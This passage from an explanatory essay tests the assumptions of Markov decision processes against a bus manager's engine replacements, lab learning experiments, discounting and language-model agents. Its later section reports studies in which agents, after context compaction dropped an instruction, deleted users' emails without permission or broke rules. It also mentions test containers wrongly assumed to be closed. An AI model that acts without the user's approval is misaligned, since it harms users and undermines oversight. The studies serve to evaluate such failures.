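Given this month's mileage and decision, next month's mileage must not depend on this month's unobserved costs, and next month's unobserved costs may depend only on next month's mileage. Mileage is then also a sufficient state for the statistician. An engine that rattles for three months in a row would violate this assumption.

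Rust set γ to 0.9999 per month and used the company's records of what a replacement cost to convert his estimates into dollars:

| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Estimated rise in monthly costs per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 199,733 | 257,336 |

(Rust's published estimates in fact give about $3.91 for the newer buses.) The model explains why Zurcher replaced the newer engines sooner even though they cost more to replace. By Rust's estimates, their running costs rose more than twice as fast.

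For the 1975 buses, the model predicts an average of 287,892 miles at replacement. This is about 30,600 miles above the recorded average, or just under half of the standard deviation in the records. Rust also showed Zurcher several curves for the monthly chance of replacement. Zurcher chose the curves that levelled off at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles, and these came from Rust's preferred versions of the model.

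In the model, however, Zurcher's decisions depend heavily on the unobserved costs. On the same dollar scale, e₀ and e₁ each have a standard deviation of about $960 for the 1975 buses, while an engine with 300,000 miles costs only about $100 a month more to run than a new one. The model is therefore good at predicting how often Zurcher replaces engines of a given mileage, but not at predicting which engine he will replace this month.

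Rust also tested the independence assumption by checking whether last month's decision helped to predict this month's. He found no strong evidence of this for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but last month's decision did help to predict this month's for the newer buses (p = 0.004), perhaps because they differed from one another in ways that the model ignored. The mileage had a similar problem, since the exact odometer readings showed that a bus that travelled far in one month tended to travel far in the next. This link was no longer significant at the 1% level once Rust had grouped the readings into intervals. The model's list of actions was also incomplete, because the company could move an ageing bus to a quieter route.

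### Pressing a button to avoid a loss

Zurcher could plausibly take either of his two actions whenever he wanted. In a laboratory task with equally simple actions, people turn out to be less free. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, showed 47 adults four abstract images, 60 times each. After each image, the participants could press a button or do nothing, and they had to learn by trial and error which was right:

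| Image | Correct response | Average result if correct | Average result if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press | win £0.80 | win £0.20 |
| 2 | Do nothing | win £0.80 | win £0.20 |
| 3 | Press | lose £0.20 | lose £0.80 |
| 4 | Do nothing | lose £0.20 | lose £0.80 |

The correct response improves the average result by £0.60 in every row, so an agent that freely selects its actions should learn all four about equally well. But the participants were better at learning to press when pressing won money than when it avoided a loss, and the reverse was true for learning to do nothing. The statistical evidence for this pattern was very strong (F = 40.15, p < 0.001). Only 26 of the 47 participants met a standard that included responding correctly to every image at least 80% of the time in the second half of the experiment.

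Participants could press a button when they wanted to, and they almost never pressed the wrong one of the two. A liking for pressing or a dislike of effort can't explain the pattern either, because it would shift behaviour in the same direction for wins and losses. Participants also learned about as well from losses as from wins overall.

The model that fitted best resembles the one for pigeons that peck at a light and lose their food. If Q is the learned value of a response and V(s) the learned value of the image, the two responses score

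press: Q(s, press) + b + πV(s)

do nothing: Q(s, do nothing),

where b is a constant tendency to press and π, here a number, is the strength of the innate response. An image that promises money encourages pressing, and one that threatens a loss discourages it.

We can see the effect by setting π = 1 and b = 0 and assuming a participant knows the average result of each response. For image 2, doing nothing scores 0.8. If the participant always did nothing, V would be 0.8 and pressing would score 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so they start to press. This lowers V, and the two scores become equal when they press on a third of the trials.

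With image 3, the same person could get stuck either pressing or not pressing, depending on how they began. Someone who never presses has V = −0.8, so pressing scores −0.2 − 0.8 = −1, which is worse than the −0.8 for doing nothing. Someone who always presses has V = −0.2, so pressing scores −0.4 and they keep pressing.

The size of the effect probably depends on the task. *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping* reports that, in another task that required people to stop or change a response, those who earned rewards and those who avoided punishments performed very similarly. The paper suggests that the results may differ because each image used by Guitart-Masip and colleagues indicated both an action and a kind of outcome.

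People may also place some value on acting itself. After a similar learning task, participants in *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* preferred images that had required a press to images that had required none, and the difference in what they had earned from the images couldn't explain this. A modeller who counts only money as reward would miss this preference.

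### Two stages and two ways to learn

An experimenter usually knows the correct state for a task, but participants may base their choices on something else. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task designed to detect this. Participants first choose between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue one otherwise, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These four chances drift slowly, so there is always something to learn.

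Suppose a participant chooses A, unexpectedly arrives at the blue screen and wins. There are two ways to learn from this:

- A model-free learner strengthens the choices that led to a reward, so it becomes more likely to choose A again.
- A model-based learner works out where each symbol leads. If the win raises its estimate for the blue screen by 0.1, the value of B rises by 0.07 and the value of A by only 0.03, so it becomes more likely to choose B.

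For the model-based learner, the current estimates for the four final symbols are a sufficient state, so its next choice doesn't depend on whether A or B came before the win. The model-free learner's next choice does depend on this, which means it responds to history that the experimenter's state leaves out.

The 17 participants, who each made about 200 first-stage choices, seemed to use both model-free and model-based learning. They tended to repeat a first choice after a win, but this tendency depended on whether that choice had led to its usual second screen. When Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the two learners, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that researchers had associated with model-free prediction errors, also reflected both kinds of learning. It reflected model-based values more strongly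 in people whose choices were more model-based.

In *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare dispute this reading. They argue that many participants plan ahead, but with a wrong model of the task. For example, someone might think that each symbol will probably lead to the same screen as last time. If A led to the blue screen and a win, this person chooses A again to return to the blue screen, but if A led there and won nothing, they avoid it. These choices look model-free even though the person planned them.

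To test this, Feher da Silva and Hare gave participants more detailed instructions. Their 2018 poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, describes two versions of the task that used a story to explain the rare transitions. One story was about a magic carpet (21 participants) and the other was about a spaceship (24 participants). With the better instructions, people made mostly model-based choices, with little or no model-free influence. Feher da Silva and Hare also found evidence that many participants misunderstand the usual version.

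The result is strong evidence that instructions matter, but weaker evidence that people have no model-free learning. Not every attempt to repeat it has found purely model-based choices, and a story may encourage people to plan when they otherwise wouldn't. People also seem poor at discovering the structure themselves. Neuroscience News' *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems?* describes an experiment in which only a small minority of 200 people developed a model-based strategy from experience alone.

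The standard test for planning can also indicate planning where there is none. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that under some changes to the design, a purely model-free learner produces the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning. So modellers can't identify a participant's strategy from either pattern unless they also know what the participant believes about the task. Asking participants where they think each symbol leads, or testing their predictions directly, would help.

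Even a correct estimate of the mixture may apply only to one setting. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports that people shift between the two kinds of control depending on the demands of the environment.

### Learning faster when payoffs change

The drifting payoffs in the two-stage task gave people a reason to keep learning. Behrens and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the Value of Information in an Uncertain World*, asked whether people also adjust how fast they learn. Their participants repeatedly chose between a blue and a green option. In a stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase, the more likely colour was correct 80% of the time, but the colours swapped roles every 30 or 40 trials.

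The best fixed step size differs between these phases. The table shows the typical error in the estimated probability, assuming a swap every 35 trials:

| Step size | Stable phase | Volatile phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Behrens and colleagues found that people's step sizes were indeed larger when the payoffs were volatile.

People in this task therefore don't behave like a learner with a fixed step size, or like one that assumes the rules never change. They could be tracking how volatile the payoffs are, which a modeller can represent by adding volatility to the hidden state. Or they could have noticed that there are only two conditions, "mostly blue" and "mostly green", and be tracking which one applies, as the recycling robot did with the busy and quiet modes of its office. Fitting a step size to such a person's choices would also give a large value.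 The experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by suddenly introducing a third condition, such as blue being correct half the time.

### Preferences that reverse as a reward approaches

Like the rules of the environment, a person's preferences can change over time. Preferences between delayed rewards are stationary if they stay the same when we add an equal delay to both rewards. An MDP with a fixed discount factor implies stationary preferences, because the extra delay multiplies both values by the same number.

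Psychologists often describe people with hyperbolic discounting instead. A reward of size A that is D days away has the value

A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 0.05, and someone can have £50 on a certain day or £60 ten days later:

| Days until the £50 | Value of £50 | Value of £60 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.33 | 9.23 | £60 |
| 30 | 20.00 | 20.00 | neither |
| 0 | 50.00 | 40.00 | £50 |

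The person plans to wait for the £60 but changes their mind in the last month. With exponential discounting, when the £50 is d days away, the two values are 50γᵈ and 60γᵈ⁺¹⁰. The person prefers the £60 when 1.2γ¹⁰ > 1, which means γ is above about 0.982. This condition doesn't depend on d, so for any fixed γ the preference is the same every day, and no value of γ produces the reversal.

Someone who foresees the reversal may want to prevent it. With 100 days to go, the person in the table would pay up to 0.90 to guarantee getting the £60. An agent in an MDP would never pay to remove one of its options, because removing an option can't raise the maximum value available. A modeller could make the MDP fit this behaviour by adding a reward or cost for temptation, but would then have to explain where that reward or cost came from.

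Showing that someone's preference really reverses takes care. Researchers often ask both questions on the same day, and a typical participant prefers £50 today to £60 in ten days, but £60 in 110 days to £50 in 100 days. These answers look like those in the table, but Peter Sozou pointed out in 1998 that a consistent agent can give them too.

Suppose the agent worries that something will prevent the payment. It doesn't know the daily risk, but thinks the risk averages 5% and that lower risks are more likely than higher ones. If its beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution, the probability that a payment survives D days is exactly 1/(1 + 0.05D). The agent therefore gives the same two answers as the hyperbolic discounter. But if 100 days pass without a problem, it concludes that the risk is low. The chance of surviving ten more days is now 120/130, so the £60 is worth 55.4 and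 the agent waits for it as planned. An experimenter has to ask again after 100 days to tell the two agents apart.

### Discount factors that depend on the state

A discount factor may also vary in ways that have nothing to do with inconsistency. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what rational preferences over long sequences of decisions have to look like. The objects of preference are prospects, each of which is a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis assumes that the earlier history doesn't affect these preferences and adds seven axioms. Four of them (asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity) are a version of the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms that Bowling and colleagues also use. The other three concern behaviour over time:

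- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that would produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
- Dynamic consistency: once the agent has taken the first step of a plan, it ranks the possible continuations as it did before.
- Horizon continuity: what the agent does in the very distant future makes a vanishing difference.

From these axioms, Pitis proves that the utility of a prospect satisfies

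U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of what follows).

This is the Bellman equation for a policy, except that the discount Γ can depend on the state and action. Unlike the discount in Bowling and colleagues' result, Γ may exceed 1 for some states and actions, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

For example, suppose someone has to walk along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. They can jump down one path at a time but can't climb up. They value the low path at 100, the middle at 0 and the high at 50. From the middle path, they value jumping down at once at 80 and jumping after one more step at 70. From the high path, they value jumping down twice in a row at 70 and taking one more step first at 60.

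No fixed γ below 1 fits all these values. A step along the middle path followed by a future worth 80 is worth 70 in total, so the step's reward must be 70 − 80γ, and staying on that path forever is worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ). By the same reasoning, staying on the high path forever is worth (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ). This is always 10 less than the value of staying on the middle path, but this person values the high path at 50 more. All the values fit if the discount is 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 for staying on the middle path and 0.9 for the other moves.

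Pitis's argument is about what a rational person could prefer, and he offers no evidence that anyone has such preferences. He does cite a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which concludes that the usual discounted utility model "has little empirical support" as a description of people. But a discount that depends on the state can't explain the reversal over the £50 and the £60, because dynamic consistency rules out such reversals. A person who is less patient on holiday than at work may still satisfy the axioms, but not if they keep abandoning their own plans when the time comes to act.

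Pitis also proves that an MDP with a fixed γ can always reproduce the optimal behaviour and its values. On the cliff, the best policy is to jump down as soon as possible. For any γ, we can choose rewards that make the same policy optimal and give it the same value from each path. An observer who only watches this person jump can't learn which discount they use.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

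Rust's data show how large this problem can be. The table compares a patient Zurcher (γ = 0.9999) with a myopic one (γ = 0), who considers only the current month's costs. Each number is a log-likelihood for the newer buses, a measure of fit for which values closer to 0 are better:

| Allowed shape of the cost curve | Patient | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −132.39 | −134.75 |
| Quadratic | −131.33 | −131.53 |
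| Cubic | −131.06 | −131.18 |
| Any shape | −110.83 | −110.83 |

When the cost curve is a straight line, the patient model fits significantly better (p = 0.03, and 0.053 for the 1975 buses). This advantage shrinks as the curve becomes more flexible and disappears when the curve can take any shape. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) later replicated Rust's estimates and tests after resolving some discrepancies in how Rust's data had been processed.

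It must disappear, because the data give only one number for each mileage, the probability of replacement P(x). For a myopic manager, v₀(x) = −c(x) and v₁(x) = −R, so the cost curve

c(x) = R + ln( P(x) / (1 − P(x)) )

reproduces any such record exactly. A patient manager with a different cost curve reproduces it too. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, treat the problem in general. Even someone who knows every choice probability exactly can't recover the rewards without first fixing the discount factor, the distribution of the unobserved costs and the reward for one of the actions.

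All these models still assume that the agent makes the best choice it can. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. Suppose we see the recycling robot search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. Among the explanations are:

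- It wants cans and plans well, with γ = 0.9.
- It has γ = 0 and simply likes recharging, which gives it an immediate reward of 1.5.
- It wants the opposite of what the first robot wants, and always chooses the action that is worst by its own standard.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this policy whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick out the right one, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A planner that ignores the reward, for example, needs little more description than the policy itself. We have the same uncertainty about the person who keeps pressing the button at image 2. They may want the money but be unable to hold back, they may enjoy pressing, or they may have misunderstood the task.

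If some MDP can fit almost any pattern of choices, a good fit is only weak evidence that a person is an MDP agent with the estimated rewards.

Researchers can answer this objection by using evidence other than choices. Rust knew what replacing an engine cost, so running costs can be expressed in dollars. If the manager were myopic, his choices for the newer buses would imply that running costs rise by about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles. An engine with 300,000 miles would then cost about $7,500 a month more to run than a new one, which is close to the price of replacing it. Zurcher said that these costs rise very slowly, so the myopic explanation is hard to believe even though it fits his choices.

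Magnac and Thesmar show that the discount factor γ can also be recovered if we assume that something affects the future without affecting present rewards. Suppose the company announces that rebuilt engines will be half price next year. A myopic manager would ignore the announcement because it doesn't change this month's costs, while a patient one would delay some replacements, and the number he delays is evidence about γ.

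An experimenter can create such differences by changing the transitions. If we unplug the recycling robot's charger, so that a recharge leaves the battery low, the robot rewarded for cans will start searching with a low battery, which is now worth 13.09. The robot rewarded for recharging will keep trying to recharge. This experiment works only if the robots detect the change and their rewards stay the same. The second assumption can be doubtful for people, who may care about being watched or tested.

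A change in the price of engines would have helped show whether Zurcher was patient or myopic. Rust calculated how many engines each kind of manager would buy at different prices for the parts. The two curves cross at the actual price of $4,343 for the 1975 buses, and the myopic manager responds much more strongly to price changes. Prices had barely changed during the years Rust studied, so he couldn't tell from the records which curve Zurcher would follow.

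## Judging the model for artificial agents

An artificial agent is easier to check against the assumptions of a Markov decision process than a pigeon or a maintenance manager, because its designers can read its program and record all its inputs and outputs. For a few artificial agents, the assumptions hold because someone built the agent and its environment to satisfy them.

### Programs that play board games

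The rules of chess define most of an MDP. They determine the legal moves in each position and the result of each move, and they don't change between games. A chess program also makes the move it chooses. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 2,000 papers on reinforcement learning environments, uses chess and Go as examples of games in which the player sees the full state and needs no history.

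Chess satisfies the Markov assumption only if the state contains more than the arrangement of the pieces. A player whose king has moved can't castle later, even if the king has returned to its original square, and a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. A designer can add these facts to the state because the rules specify which parts of the past matter.

The rules of a game don't determine how the opponent plays. If a program trains against copies of itself, its opponent changes as it learns, so the MDP each player faces changes too. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains language models on games this way, uses a two-player Markov game in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

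Robots fit the assumptions less well. A robot sees only part of its surroundings, and friction can change while its task, such as grasping a cup, stays the same. But a few joint angles and speeds describe much of what matters for an arm's next movement, and similar values recur with every swing. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, can have an exact record of the text it has read and written, but the same text rarely recurs, and the agent can't observe most of the world that the text refers to.

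### Tokens as actions

A language model writes one token at a time, so the simplest way to describe it as an MDP is to treat each token as an action and the text so far, including the user's request, as the state. *Agent-R1* (2025) points out that the transition is then deterministic, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. The Markov property holds trivially, since the state contains the entire history.

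For the same reason, states hardly ever recur. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Language models can still learn because their neural networks respond similarly to similar texts, which an MDP does not guarantee.

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, argue that using the history as the state limits what language models can learn. Their first example is a combination lock with ten positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A small network that saw its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps. A network that saw only its past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000. The lock has only ten positions to learn about, but a sequence of nine actions can produce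 512 different histories.

Yuan and Xie then trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three kinds of logic puzzle. The table shows its accuracy:

| Puzzle | State is the history of moves | State is the current board |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki (placing numbers) | 0.2% | 75.0% |

Both kinds of state have the Markov property, because the starting board and the moves together determine the current board. The large differences therefore come from how hard each state is to learn from. Part of the gain may also come from letting a separate component track the board instead of the model. Yuan and Xie suggest that a programming agent could similarly use a snapshot of the code and the latest test results as its state. It is less clear that this snapshot would be sufficient, since it might not show which solutions the user had already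 rejected.

### Whole outputs as actions

*Let It Flow* (2025) objects to token-level models because the vast majority of tokens have no effect outside the text. It groups tokens into one action when together they change the environment. Many other papers treat a complete output, such as a tool call with the reasoning before it, as one action. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that with actions defined this way, the MDP for a task that ends after a single answer reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice and no later states.

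The discount factor has to suit what counts as an action, as well as the length of a step. If the agent writes 1,000 tokens for each tool call, a γ of 0.99 per call corresponds to about 0.99999 per token.

When each whole output is treated as an action, the agent's next observation depends on things the text may not show, such as file contents, the condition of a server or what a user wants. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses a POMDP. In its example, an agent in a text adventure types "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, while the rest of the game world stays hidden. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a POMDP and adds a tool interface and a memory with its own update rule.

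*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) instead uses an MDP whose states are interaction histories. This is compatible with a POMDP description, because the full history of a POMDP is itself a Markov state.

Modelling a task as a POMDP doesn't ensure that the agent can cope with hidden states. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) uses a POMDP but defines a policy that depends only on the goal and the current observation. In one of its test environments, a simulated household robot has to find objects and can perceive only what is near it. A robot whose policy had exactly this form couldn't remember which cupboards it had already searched.

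### Where MiniMax draws the boundary

A language-model agent also needs a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that runs the model in a loop. The harness carries out the model's tool calls and decides what text the model sees next. MiniMax (2026), in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, a technical report on the company's language models, counts only the model as the agent. The boundary is at the model's output, and the harness is part of the environment. The MDP then has these parts:

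- The state sₜ is the content of the context window, which is all the text the model can see at that step. It includes the task, the earlier conversation and the results of tool calls.
- The action aₜ is one complete output. It may contain reasoning, a tool call, a message to a sub-agent or a request to change the context.
- The environment carries out the request and returns an observation oₜ.
- The next state is sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), where f may add to the context, cut it or rewrite it.

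The function f describes how the harness builds the next context. A full transition function would also have to give the probability of each oₜ, which depends on files and servers outside the context. So the equation by itself doesn't make the context a sufficient state.

This boundary agrees with Sutton and Barto's rule of control as long as the model can't rewrite the harness at will. In one MiniMax experiment, the model M2.7 spent 100 rounds analysing failures and changing the code of a programming harness without human help. This raised performance on the company's own tests by 30%. An MDP can describe such an agent if the state includes the harness's code, but the context window must then include the code, or the model won't observe the full state.

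In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) draw the agent's boundary around both the model and the scaffold, treating them as two parts of one policy. In more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold only 1.5%.

The harness made more difference in *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), where more elaborate harnesses scored up to 15.7 percentage points higher than ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. The two results are compatible, because Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two basic scaffolds, one of them ReAct, while Li, Li and colleagues tested eight harness frameworks. When the harness matters this much, a test score measures the model and harness together, even if the agent in the MDP is only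 the model.

### When the harness shortens the text

As long as the harness only adds text, the context window contains the full history and has the Markov property. A long task eventually fills the window, and many harnesses then replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction.

Suppose one agent changed a setting in a file an hour ago and another agent did not, and neither agent's summary mentions the setting. The two agents now have identical contexts and give the same command to run the program that uses the setting, but they get different results. We could have predicted the difference from the discarded history, so the context is no longer a sufficient state.

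Losing state doesn't always do much harm. In MiniMax's web search tests, the harness deleted all the model's replies and all tool results whenever they took the context past 30% of its maximum length (about 58,000 tokens for a 192,000-token window). The model was then more or less back at the original question. A deterministic policy would have repeated the same searches for as long as the websites gave the same results. M2.7 chose its tokens partly at random, so its next attempt could differ, and it scored 77.8 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Randomness helped the agent in the two identical rooms for a similar reason. Searching also doesn't change the web, so starting again wastes work but does little other damage.

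Forgetting an instruction is more serious. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when a message told it to carry on, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100. The summary included the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those and in 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The wording of the summary may explain some of these, since at least one summary had changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam.

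The user's instruction doesn't help predict how the mailbox will respond to a command, but it does affect the reward, because deleting an email against the user's wishes is worse than deleting it with permission. A test of the Markov property based only on predicting observations would therefore not detect the loss of the instruction.

In a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Summaries of shorter texts kept more, up to about 90% on one dataset when the text was 10,000 tokens long. A separate program that extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary kept over 90% of them in all three main test settings.

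*Governance Decay* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. Agents never broke a rule while it was in their full context, but broke it 30% of the time after one compaction. In another test, one model broke the rule 60% of the time when the experimenters left it out of the summary, and never when they put it back into the same summary. The violation rate depended on which model wrote the summary rather than on which model acted on it.

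Where we draw the boundary between agent and environment affects whom we hold responsible for the deleted emails. If the summariser belongs to the environment, the agent's policy may be good for the contexts it receives. A user who wants to know whether the whole system will delete emails has to draw the boundary around both the summariser and the policy.

Later compactions do less damage than the first. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules is missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If each compaction removed a third of the remaining rules, only 0.05 rules would be left on average after ten. Rules that survive the first compaction therefore seem to have a good chance of surviving later ones.

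The same paper finds that no alternative consistently does better than ordinary summaries, even when the harness saves the full earlier text to a file. That file is memory stored in the environment, and it helps only if the agent opens it and finds the right passage.

An agent can also do worse when it loses text that wouldn't help predict the environment. MiniMax compared keeping the model's earlier reasoning with removing it and leaving only the tool calls and their results. The model did better with the reasoning, especially on long search and programming tasks, though MiniMax's report doesn't give the size of the gain. Reasoning doesn't change any files, so a context without it can still have the Markov property, but the model then has to work out its plan again at every step.

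### Whether outputs are free actions

A language model can write any text, but only some texts are valid commands. Suppose a language model controls the recycling robot and writes "charge up" when the software accepts only "recharge". The software might do nothing, or it might match the text to the wrong command and send the robot to search. If the modeller defines the actions as "search", "wait" and "recharge", this agent doesn't always carry out the action it chose.

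With MiniMax's boundary, the action is the text itself. The model always produces the text it chose, and any misreading of that text becomes part of the transition function. This works for training as long as the log contains the model's own text. If the log contains the software's corrected version, the training program credits the model with something it didn't write, much as Q-learning did for the robot with the worn docking arm. MiniMax also penalizes badly formatted tool calls, which reduces the number of unusable outputs.

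Even a valid command can miss its target or fail. Szot and colleagues point out that an agent that controls a phone by giving the coordinates of each tap may miss the button if its outputs are too random. Li and colleagues make 25% of the calls to their simulated services fail. If these errors are independent, an agent that needs ten successful calls has only a 6% chance of completing them without an error. If it can retry each failed call once, its chance of completing all ten is 52%. An observer who assumed that calls always work would mistake the retries for wasted actions.

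The available actions can also depend on the state. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent can click only on the options on the current page.

Free action selection also requires that the choice and the outcome share no hidden cause. To produce some of its training data, MiniMax gave the model detailed expert advice while it worked, then removed part of that advice from the recorded context. The missing advice is a hidden cause of the model's actions, but it doesn't bias the estimated effect of those actions if it affects the outcome only through what the model writes. Records from real users carry a greater risk of bias, because an experienced user may both steer the agent towards certain actions and correct its mistakes afterwards, which would make those actions look better than they are.

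An agent whose actions are free may still fail to choose the best one it could identify. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear formula to rank actions by value from a language model's internal activity. They tested three models on a five-by-five grid where the agent saw only the neighbouring squares. In 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model, the formula picked the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. The weakest model moved back and forth between the same actions at some point in 81.2% of its attempts.

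These are older and fairly small models, so the figures may not apply to the best agents of 2026. The formula might also pick up information that the models have no way of using. But when Luo, Pan and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with better actions, the agents did better, which suggests that the models could use at least some of that information. An observer who concluded from the looping that a model preferred to go back and forth would make the same mistake as someone who thought the pigeons preferred pecking to food.

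### Environments without a list of states

Li and colleagues define environments without listing any states at all. They argue that an agent that reads emails and holds conversations faces an effectively infinite number of states, even if the program behind the test is just a few small databases. Their definition has three parts: a task in ordinary language, a set of tools with a log of every call, and a list of checks. The score for a session τ with log L is

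Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ(τ, L),

where each check cᵢ gives a number between 0 and 1, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With this definition, a language model can write a new environment without working out any transitions. Li and colleagues generated 1,040 environments for about $80.

The environment has states even though the definition leaves them out. In the full scoring system, for example, one forbidden call at any point reduces the session's score to zero. An MDP of the task would have to record whether the agent had already made such a call, because a later success counts only if it hasn't.

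The definition also doesn't specify what else the agent could affect. Li and colleagues deal with this by running each task in a container without internet access. If the container is closed, its databases, files and running programs make up the whole state of the environment. Developers disclosed in 2026 that test environments they had assumed were closed were connected to live systems, so the designers' state space was wrong. The agent's observations may look the same whether or not the container is closed, so a tester has to check from outside, for example by recording all traffic that leaves the container.

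### Rules that change after training

Websites change their layouts and companies update their tools, so an agent may face different rules from those it learned. Li and colleagues note that fixed benchmarks become less useful as live websites change. A high score on a saved copy of a website doesn't show how well the agent will handle later versions.

If the harness is part of the environment, moving a model to a new harness changes the transition function, so the differences in score between harnesses give some idea of how much such a change can matter. MiniMax varies the harness when it collects training data so that the model doesn't depend on one arrangement of tools.

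A new model version can change either the policy or the environment. Updating the agent's own model gives it a new policy, which an MDP allows. But if the agent passes work to a sub-agent that runs on a different model, updating that model changes the response to the same request.

The reward for the same outputs can also change over time. MiniMax adds a bonus for finishing quickly, measured in real time, so the same outputs earn less when the servers are busy. The context isn't a sufficient state for predicting the reward unless it includes the elapsed time and the server load, even in a task where the environment doesn't change while the agent computes.

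### Whether the MDP has to describe the agent

A company that trains language models could accept all these failures and reply that it uses the MDP only to derive a training algorithm. The mathematics largely supports this reply. Many of the algorithms are policy gradient methods, which have the model attempt a task many times and then raise the probability of the outputs that led to high rewards.

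Let θ be the model's adjustable parameters, R(τ) the total reward for an attempt τ, and J(θ) the expected total reward. The probability of an attempt is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms don't contain θ, so they disappear when we take the derivative. This leaves

∇J(θ) = expected value of R(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

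where ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ for the fastest increase. The result holds even if the environment responds to the full history or to hidden files. MiniMax can therefore train on pairs of a context and an output without modelling how the harness produced the context.

The formula also shows why it may not matter whether the actions are tokens or whole outputs. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, gives every token in an attempt the same credit, as *Resolving Action Bottleneck* notes. Both descriptions then give the same gradient, apart from practical adjustments such as limits on the size of each update.

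The defence is weaker for algorithms that estimate the value of each state. PPO, another popular algorithm, does this for every token. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that when an agent uses tools, the state usually grows by one token but sometimes by a block of tool output, which adds noise to the value estimates. Compaction can cause a further error if it leaves two contexts looking the same when the files behind them differ, because one estimate can't be right for both.

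Even the gradient formula assumes that the environment doesn't depend on θ. That assumption fails if the harness passes work to sub-agents that run on the same model, because each update also changes the sub-agents. The formula holds again if training also counts the sub-agents' outputs as actions.

A correct gradient also doesn't guarantee the best possible policy. The theorem that an optimal policy needs no memory assumes a sufficient state, and an agent whose harness drops text may need memory it doesn't have. The gradient is specific to the harness and tools used in training.

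The defence fails completely when someone uses the MDP to draw conclusions about the finished agent. Whether the agent will keep following an instruction, or whether a test can affect anything outside its container, depends on what the real state includes. The developers of an email agent could compute the gradient correctly at every step of training and still wrongly expect the agent to wait for permission after its harness has summarised the conversation.
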